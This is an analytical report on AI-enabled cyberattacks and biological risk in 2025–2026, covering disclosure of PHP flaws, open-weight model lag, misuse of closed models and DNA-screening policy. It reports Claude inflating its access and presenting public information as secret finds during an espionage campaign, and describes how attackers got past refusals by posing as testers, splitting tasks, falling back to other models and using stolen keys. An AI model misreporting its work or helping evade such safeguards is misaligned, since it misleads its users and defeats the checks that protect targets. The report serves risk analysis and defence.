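Two teams had independently found the flaws and told the PHP Foundation. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's models as part of a programme to repair open-source software, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that details of the exploit leaked well before the fix was ready, and that OpenAI announced the discovery to a much wider audience the same day. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first fix did not cover older versions of PHP. Some governments in Europe and Canada took websites offline for updates.

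Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions. Hacktron, a security company that reviewed the month's incidents, found that confirmed successes were much rarer. The clearest case of a successful attack is the 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the American government. Wiz had not seen any attack succeed from start to finish in its own data.

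Attempts far outnumber successes because an exploit for one PHP server rarely works on another. The attacker has to adapt it to each target's version and configuration. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models failed. Closed models had helped to build the exploit in August, so by the end of October the lag for this task had lasted about two months and was still growing. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

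Several other flaws became public in the same week.

- Criminals attacked Plex, a program for home media servers, about a day after a researcher described its flaws in detail. They installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Plex had released a fix in early August.
- Attackers tried to exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression program. When a security firm repeated one documented attempt in its laboratory, the last step failed in all 50 tries.
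- GitLab, a service for storing code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating, and no one had publicly reported an attack on it. An earlier GitLab flaw did attract attacks.
- A researcher found weak keys at eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Google's Chrome blocked them within two hours, and there was no confirmed misuse.

The pressure continued into November. Hackaday describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger over the internet without logging in. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and Claude wrote a working exploit for some servers. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October, but two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature exposed, and saw someone apparently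 scanning for them. Hackaday knew of no mass attack.

OpenAI also ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel in mid-October. For about $1.2 million, it produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. These are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine, but a weakness in any other program can provide that access.

### What caused the strain

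Open weights may have contributed to some attacks, but they are a poor explanation for this episode. GLM-5.3 is an obvious suspect because the first recorded attack on PHP came 50 days after its weights were released. But defenders found the PHP flaws with closed models, and the open models that Hacktron tested could not adapt the exploit. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the computers used against the firewalls but has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, let alone that GLM-5.3 did.

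Some attackers also used closed models that autumn in campaigns against hundreds of organisations, so restricting weights does not keep a capability from every criminal. But these campaigns don't explain why so many serious flaws needed fixing in the same few weeks.

The best-supported cause is that researchers using AI were finding flaws faster than others could repair them. Google's threat researchers estimate that AI has doubled the monthly number of published vulnerabilities this year, according to the Center for AI Safety. Microsoft's October update, its largest ever, fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called fixing PHP a slow, manual process and expected it to fail as discoveries increased.

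Installing the fixes was just as difficult. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Many of these machines were hard to recognise as PHP servers. The firewall's control page ran on PHP, and its owner had to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix. Alpine Linux, a free operating system, first installed the wrong GitLab update. Its next update still left the flaw open, because Alpine's version of GitLab used a component that GitLab's fix did not cover.

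These failures would have occurred without any open-weight model. They came partly from defensive programmes, since OpenAI and Google were trying to make PHP safer. Even so, leaving the flaws alone would not necessarily have been safer. Someone attempted the attack before publication, and Amazon could not tell where the attacker had obtained the details. The attacker may have learned of the defenders' work, but may also have found the flaws independently, in which case every PHP site would have remained open to the attacker if the researchers had said nothing.

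### Would an open Mythos in April have been "fine"?

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and over a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. He expected that an open Mythos would have led to more attacks and some real damage, but that it would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden collapse.

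Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but admits to being nervous about it. He no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder, which clearly happened in October, and public infrastructure failing, which he had not seen.

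Lambert was replying to people who had predicted much worse. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expected chaos, because attackers would be able to exploit previously unknown flaws in nearly all software. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Brockman warned that open models of this quality would significantly accelerate the threat.

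Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had already argued that open models could be dangerous without matching Mythos. Criminal groups could run one privately and use it for many ordinary tasks, such as moving through a victim's network, and most of these groups are not held up by any single difficult step. If Saxe is right, the harm from open models would be a gradual increase in familiar kinds of attacks, and reports of spectacular new exploits would be a poor way to detect it.

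A more serious weakness in Lambert's comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos Preview to search for flaws for almost five months. If Mythos had been released openly in April, software would not have had the resulting repairs and companies would not have had that warning. The quiet September could therefore mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start had reduced it. A month was also too short to tell, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often discover intrusions late.

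However, the slow repair of open-source software gives Lambert some support. If maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws Anthropic had found when GLM-5.3 came out, open-source software was not much safer in August than in April. That would make it harder to credit the head start for the absence of a disaster. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple may have fixed far more. An early open release would also have helped defenders outside Glasswing. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models blocked the work.

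The predictions on both sides were too vague to tell which side was right. "Severe" consequences and "more or less fine" could both describe October, when governments took websites offline but confirmed damage from the PHP flaws remained small. Predictions about the number of successful break-ins, or about hours of lost electricity or hospital care, could have been checked.

Some people doubt that the answer should affect policy much. A Lawfare commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and argues that governments should concentrate on cybersecurity instead. That work would still take time. On 22 October the Anthropic engineer Jason Clinton urged security chiefs to ask their boards for help with basic protections, saying they would have to hold on for about 18 months. That means until April 2028, two years after the announcement of Mythos Preview. With a window of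 143 days, they would be exposed for about 20 of those 24 months. The 18-month figure is one engineer's rough guess, but a few more weeks of delay would hardly change the result.

### What would show that the head start helped

The number of flaws found doesn't show how much safer the software became, because attackers might not have found the same ones. A direct test would have GLM-5.3 attack the early April and late August versions of the same programs, with the same budget for each version. If it broke the August versions much less often, the software had become safer. Researchers could repeat the test on comparable programs whose developers had no early access. Since both groups had access to ordinary AI tools, a larger improvement among Glasswing's partners would be good evidence that the programme helped. Epoch's work on Firefox suggests that such a test is affordable once someone has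 built the environment.

It would also help to know how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. The PHP case is encouraging because two teams using different models found the same flaw, and an early fix would have prevented anyone who found it later from using it. The Linux case is less encouraging because other contributors fixed more than 100 further flaws of the same general kind during the ten days of OpenAI's search, so there are evidently many of them.

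The required overlap is high because an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. Suppose defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws that an attacker's model can find, and the model finds ten of them at random. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If defenders have repaired 99%, it falls to about 10%. A head start in which defenders fix most of the accessible flaws may therefore do little to stop a patient attacker, though it would hinder one who can make only a few attempts.

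CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have exploited could provide further evidence. If Glasswing's partners account for a smaller share of new entries after 28 August than they did before April, that would suggest the programme protected them, provided attackers had not changed targets for other reasons. An attack on a flaw that a company had known about since May but not fixed would suggest the company had used the time poorly. The attacks on Plex are a different kind of failure, because the company had published its fix more than two months earlier and server owners had not installed it.

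## Misuse of closed models before open equivalents exist

An attacker who can use a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one like GLM-5.3. In 2023 anyone with a payment card could clone a voice, because the companies selling the service did little to prevent misuse. Developers of leading language models try much harder to stop hackers from using their models, but spies, criminals and political activists have used closed models to break into computers.

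### A Chinese espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

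Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to get into a network, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so the closed model mainly replaced the skilled people who would otherwise have run them.

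Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but this did not stop the campaign, because the operators claimed to be testing clients' defences and each small task looked harmless by itself. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity, then spent ten days tracing the group's accounts, banning them and warning victims. It could do this because every request passed through its own servers.

Claude also slowed the group down by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. In *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test*, Tangermann quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that Claude would exaggerate its access, so people had to check its work. These mistakes may have protected the targets more than Claude's refusals did.

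Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own records. Its motives don't show whether the story is true either, because the story embarrasses the company but also advertises how capable its model is.

### Attacks on Latin American banks in 2026

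On 21 October 2026, the security start-up Straiker reported that a criminal group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The group had been active since at least 2012 and had added the agents in recent months. The Korean broadcaster SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* reports that xAI's Grok collected information about the targets, four agents based on Claude looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model directed the operation.

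Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* points out that 400 is the number of targets, although Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* has a headline claiming that the group stole data from all of them. Straiker did not say how many break-ins succeeded or how much money the group took, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*.

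Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) reports that on 24 September Straiker found a database of 4,493 stolen records, including 903 account numbers. That is just over two account numbers for each of the 400 targets, which would be few if every break-in had succeeded, though the group may have stored more elsewhere.

The safeguards blocked some requests but didn't stop the operation. If Claude refused a task, the system sent it to Moonshot's Kimi, and if Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code the group had written in advance. Moonshot publishes the weights of some Kimi models, so the attack may not have relied only on closed models. But the group used closed models for most of the work, which suggests that it found them better or more convenient despite the risk of losing access.

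Straiker, an outside company, appears to have uncovered the attacks, whereas Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 itself. Straiker sent its findings to the developers about a week before publication. Anthropic then revoked a compromised credential, so the group was probably using someone else's account. xAI was still investigating, and Straiker had been unable to reach Moonshot. DonanımHaber notes that the group might be able to continue through other accounts.

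Outsiders could check a little more than in the GTG-1002 case. The news site The Information examined records from one institution, and Ken Huang, an adjunct professor at the University of San Francisco, reviewed Straiker's research. But Straiker did not name the banks, and Infobae cautions that the damage and the responsibility of those involved still need independent confirmation.

Other security companies have found similar attacks in the region. Trend Micro identified two campaigns, the first from late 2025, in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies and financial organisations. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described two more, including one against Brazil's financial sector. These findings make Straiker's general account more believable but do not confirm its figures.

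### How attackers get access

| Route | Share of the capability | Who gets it | Cost | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid access | Whatever the safeguards allow | Any customer | The normal price | Yes |
| Bypassed refusals | Potentially most of it | Customers who keep trying | The normal price, plus time | Yes, after detection |
| Fine-tuning service | Potentially most of it, with weaker refusals | Customers of the service | Training and use | Yes |
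| Stolen accounts | Whatever the owner can use | Thieves and their customers | Little, because the owner pays | Yes, after detection |
| Stolen weights | All of it | The thief, or everyone if he publishes them | A successful theft, plus servers | No |
| Distillation | Part of it | A rival and its customers, or everyone if it publishes the weights | Many requests, plus training | No |

Ordinary paid access is enough for some crimes because the requests look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a network of fraudulent dating apps in which Claude played invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Its instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the operators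 were using it to take the customer's money.

There are few comparable figures for how often attackers get past refusals. Hackers who stole Mexican government records took 40 minutes to do so, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. In a separate case, a developer tried more than 12,000 ways to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would have produced 12 working methods.

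Safeguards on closed models still seem stronger than those on open ones. Simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's refusals failed when Anthropic tried them on its own protected models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in British and American government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work at all.

The strongest closed models may also be better protected than the rest. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 account involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but the account can only include misuse that Anthropic detected.

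Fine-tuning services let customers train a closed model further on the developer's servers. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes without the customer intending it. But the developer keeps the weights, so it can inspect the training data, monitor the new version and shut it down. It is unclear how much criminals use these services.

Attackers steal accounts mostly by finding an *API key*, a password that lets a program use a model. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The keys' owners paid for the activist's requests, which blended in with their own. Criminals also sell stolen keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to people Anthropic doesn't serve.

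The same trade threatens programmes that restrict a strong model to trusted partners. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, but each organisation with access to a restricted model gives attackers another place to look for a key. Anthropic depended on the security of all of the about 200 organisations in Project Glasswing.

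Stealing the weights themselves would be much harder, and the developer could not undo it. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers could not stop a superpower's spies from stealing them. A state that succeeded would have the whole model without its safeguards, but it might keep the model secret so that rivals could not use it, so the theft would not necessarily give criminals the capability.

### What passes through distillation

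Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can spread a capability without anyone stealing a model or breaking into a computer. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of secretly distilling Claude and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
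| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Reuters reports them as allegations (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Outsiders would need the Chinese developers' training records to check how those developers used Claude's answers. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability passed from Claude to another model. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up training data, while Moonshot sent some of its own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers the answers as Kimi's.

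Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, has similarly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic later gave a somewhat different account, in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, the vast majority of them to Opus rather than Fable.

Distillation is cheap compared with developing a leading model. At an assumed five cents each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million, while training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. The real cost may have been lower, since Anthropic says such campaigns often use stolen cards and keys. Alibaba would still have had to train its own model on the answers.

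Hacking ability may be harder to distil than general ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, although it did much better on general tests. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters blocked the advanced cyber answers Kimi could have learned from. The low score could also be because Moonshot trained the model less on cyber tasks.

Z.ai's conduct is better evidence that filters matter. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to distil Fable's cyber skills but gave up because of its safeguards, according to Anthropic. They then turned to another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. The episode also suggests that one company's safeguards are of limited use if a competitor's model is nearly as good and easier to copy.

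Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even when the answers it is trained on contain little about dangerous subjects, because it learns to reason better in general. If so, filters on cyber questions would slow the spread of hacking ability but not prevent it. GLM-5.3's later gains fit this finding, but Z.ai had also trained the model on practice tasks in finding flaws, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better general reasoning and how much from the practice.

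Distillation probably can't explain all of the short lag. Epoch AI measured an average lag of about three and a half months from 2023 to October 2025, before any of the campaigns in the table. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, so earlier campaigns may have helped shorten the lag. But cheaper training, published research and skilled staff also help rivals catch up. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered both talent and distillation when he asked whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier.

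### Different dates for different attackers

Attackers gain access at different times, so a single date of availability is misleading. The dates below are for hacking in which AI does most of the work and a person mainly supervises. Each date marks the earliest good evidence that a given kind of attacker had this capability, though they may have had it sooner. The warning is Anthropic's public account of GTG-1002, published in November 2025.

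| Attacker | Evidence of use | Time from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled state group | September 2025 | 2 months before |
| Organised crime | March to April 2026 | 4 to 5 months after |
| Lone novice | No clear case by early November 2026 | Almost 12 months and still open |

The date for organised crime comes from Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), which found several criminal operations using Claude Code in campaigns that lasted weeks. An earlier date would also be reasonable. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a criminal who used Claude Code to extort money from at least 17 organisations, though he directed the work more closely than GTG-1002 did. Using that report as the warning would lengthen every window by about three months.

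The evidence that AI lets novices carry out sophisticated attacks is weaker than some claims suggest. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its examples mostly involve people with some training. Two members of a Chinese group that targeted about fifty organisations were computing students, and one had interned at a security company. The French-speaking activist had built a scanner to find exposed keys. These cases are good evidence that one skilled person can now do the work of a team, but they don't establish that an unskilled person can.

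If AISI's lag of four to seven months applies, open-weight models would probably have reached the level used in the GTG-1002 campaign between January and April 2026, months after a state group had the capability. For organised crime, the gap between getting the capability and its arrival in open-weight models is short, although the criminals in Check Point's cases still chose a closed model.

The time to prepare shrinks most for spying, data theft and extortion, because these attackers can use slightly weaker models and switch accounts after a ban. A government ministry that timed its defences from the first open equivalent would have started too late, since a state group was attacking before the public warning. Restricted access seems to have preserved most of the time until GLM-5.3 for attacks that need a model as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic found no attacks using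 its Mythos models up to August 2026, but it can't rule out misuse of other companies' models.

The developer's power to withdraw access also matters more for attacks that need continued use of the model. A ban can interrupt a spy who needs the model every day for months, but it won't stop a criminal who has already saved the one working exploit they needed.

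## Biological weapons: preparing before the capability spreads

No known biological attack has relied on AI, whereas security companies can date the first hacking campaigns in which AI did most of the work. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the most serious warnings rest on limited evidence and theory. Governments therefore have to decide how much to prepare based on test scores, one large laboratory trial and AI developers' own judgements.

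### When the warning came

The capability that worries most specialists is helping someone without laboratory training make a known pathogen. In 2025, Toner thought this capability was already foreseeable enough that the time to prepare had begun. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

A test published that April gave similar evidence. Researchers from the non-profit SecureBio and other institutions wrote difficult questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

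In July 2025 OpenAI classed its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the wording three developers used that year. OpenAI called its decision precautionary. Anthropic strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education. Google expected that a revised Gemini model might reach the company's own threshold within months. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic still distinguishes between known weapons, which its model could help with, and novel ones, which it could not.

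Saying that a danger can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying it has been demonstrated. No company can test the danger directly by asking novices to make a dangerous pathogen, and safer substitute experiments take months. A false alarm leads to some extra filters and annoyed customers, whereas false reassurance could lead to many deaths, so developers act before they have proof. Their announcements are therefore a good record of when the warning came but a poor guide to when models gained the capability.

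The thresholds also differ between companies, so one company's "High" can't be assumed to mean the same as another's. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's first level concerns medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and its second concerns high-impact weapons in the hands of highly skilled people.

### What happened in the laboratory

The best evidence on *uplift*, the extra help a person gets from AI compared with the internet alone, comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, with no training in laboratory methods. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI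 with the safety filters switched off. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept a cell culture healthy (one of the core tasks) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
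| Core completion rate that outside forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |

On the main question, the groups differed by a single person, which is too little to show which did better. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a later analysis. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the possibilities that AI had no effect or made success somewhat less likely, but it makes a very large improvement unlikely. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

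The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, they included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction).

One explanation for the small benefit is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to teach through text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models were often wrong. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting, because better models can give more accurate advice, but users would still have to practise the laboratory work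 themselves.

AI helped novices far more on tasks done entirely on a computer than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The laboratory trial is better evidence about making anything physical, but the models it used are now more than a year old, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents have since begun to operate specialised biological software themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial's result as a worst case. Repeating it with current models would be more useful than running another written test.

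### What open-weight models can do

On written tests, open-weight models caught up quickly. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The non-profit SaferAI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which gives no scores.

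The adaptation window may still be open if the dangerous capability is enabling a novice to do the laboratory work, because nobody has publicly shown that any model can do this. The frontier models of summer 2025 barely helped novices in the laboratory, so an open model that matched their test scores probably wouldn't have helped much either. If a good test score were the dangerous capability, the window would have lasted about four months, from April to August 2025, and closed over a year ago. Sella Nevo of RAND takes the more hopeful view of the time left for building defences in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

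A biological attack requires many physical steps to all succeed, so a model's test score alone doesn't show that someone could carry one out with its help. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success, which makes the overall chance about 0.8% (0.5⁷). Olvera concludes that the odds would still be extremely low if AI helped with some of the steps.

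That is right if AI helps with only a few steps. If it made two of the seven steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would be about 1.5%. The same modest help with all seven would raise it to about 8%, more than ten times the original figure. The trial showed no such compounding, as AI made success at the three core tasks together only an estimated 1.3 times as likely. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The sign to watch for is therefore AI that helps at every stage, including the physical ones, and a higher score on questions about one stage is weak evidence of that.

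Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME that lack of expertise was one of the main reasons past attempts to make biological weapons failed. Even a small increase in each person's chance of success could be serious if it also led more people to try.

Some developers judge a new open model by its *marginal risk*, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. By that standard, a new model adds little risk when several comparable ones are available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI's comparison of each GPT-2 version with the one before has the same weakness.

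### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from companies. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks the customer and the purpose before making the DNA. Screening could therefore stop an attacker regardless of which AI model they used.

The United States first issued voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework released in April 2024 required recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, while AI developers were issuing their warnings, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records.

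The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027, 30 months after the virology test of April 2025. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as stronger than the old framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must block jobs that approved software hasn't authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

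The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that it leaves out machines already in use and that DNA synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money for its new work.

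Making all gene synthesis providers screen requires a law. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a Senate bill from January 2026 that would do this, and the House has one too. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined version early in its next term and the Commerce Department to write the rules within a year. Even on that schedule, binding rules might not exist until early 2028. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that access to the American market will encourage foreign suppliers to screen.

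Suppliers bear most of the cost of screening. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, says in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips it may win the sale. Gammack's company would benefit from a rule that binds its rivals, but this competition is still a good reason to expect voluntary screening to leave gaps.

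Technical defenses can change much faster than the law. In October 2025 researchers reported that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. The software's makers had released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers had warned them privately before publishing. There were only a few companies to tell, and each could update its own software.

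### Limiting an outbreak

If screening fails, other defences can still reduce the number of people who fall ill. They also work against natural epidemics, so money spent on them isn't wasted even if AI helps attackers very little. The estimates below are rough and depend on what each measure requires.

| Defence | Feasible within months | Likely to take years |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Better software at suppliers that already screen | Legal duties for all suppliers, replacing old machines |
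| Early detection | More testing at existing laboratories | A permanent network that can spot unknown pathogens |
| Protective equipment | Buying and storing existing masks | New factories for a long emergency |
| Cleaner indoor air | Portable filters in hospitals and schools | Better ventilation in most buildings |
| Faster vaccines | Contracts and plans for clinical trials | Broadly effective vaccines, spare factories |

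Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, discovering an outbreak 12 days sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size. Hospitals and public laboratories could expand their testing quickly, but a system that looks for unfamiliar pathogens needs permanent staff and an agreed plan for what happens after an alarm. The start-up Radical Numerics says its AI model can identify both natural and engineered pathogens, Homeland Security Newswire reports, but better software would still need samples to analyse.

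Masks are the quickest defense to obtain because factories already make them and nobody has to identify the pathogen first. Giving ten million essential workers one disposable mask a day for 90 days would take 900 million masks. At an assumed 50 cents each, they would cost $450 million, plus storage and replacement when they expire. By comparison, the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, and decontaminating postal buildings alone cost over $200 million. Governments have to buy the masks before an outbreak, because once one begins every country will want them.

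Portable air filters are also already on sale. At an assumed $300 each, filters for a million rooms would cost $300 million, not counting electricity and spare parts. Improving ventilation in whole buildings costs far more and mostly happens when owners renovate, so it can't be finished within a lag of several months.

Vaccines take the longest to prepare. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and they built on years of earlier research. A government can sign contracts with manufacturers within months, but no one can reliably predict how long it will take to develop a vaccine against a whole family of viruses.

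Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of its job is to speed up work on vaccines. But the American government has cut some biodefence funding and left important posts empty, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relies on reporting by the *New York Times*. Several measures that could be ready within months are ordinary purchases, which mainly need money and a decision to buy.

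### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open models

Developers could gain time for the slower defences by keeping the capability out of open-weight models. Training a model to refuse doesn't achieve this, because a few hundred steps of further training can remove the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the relevant texts from the training data, so the model never learned the material.

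Their filter first searched each document for words associated with dangerous biology. In the full version of the method, a small AI classifier then read the documents that contained several such words and decided which to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The resulting models knew much less about the hazardous topics than models trained on unfiltered data, and did as well on general tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on those topics, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards.

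The protection failed when the researchers put the missing information into the model's instructions, as a search tool might. None of their defences worked when they both retrained the model and supplied the information. They tested small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might work out more of the missing information from the texts that remain.

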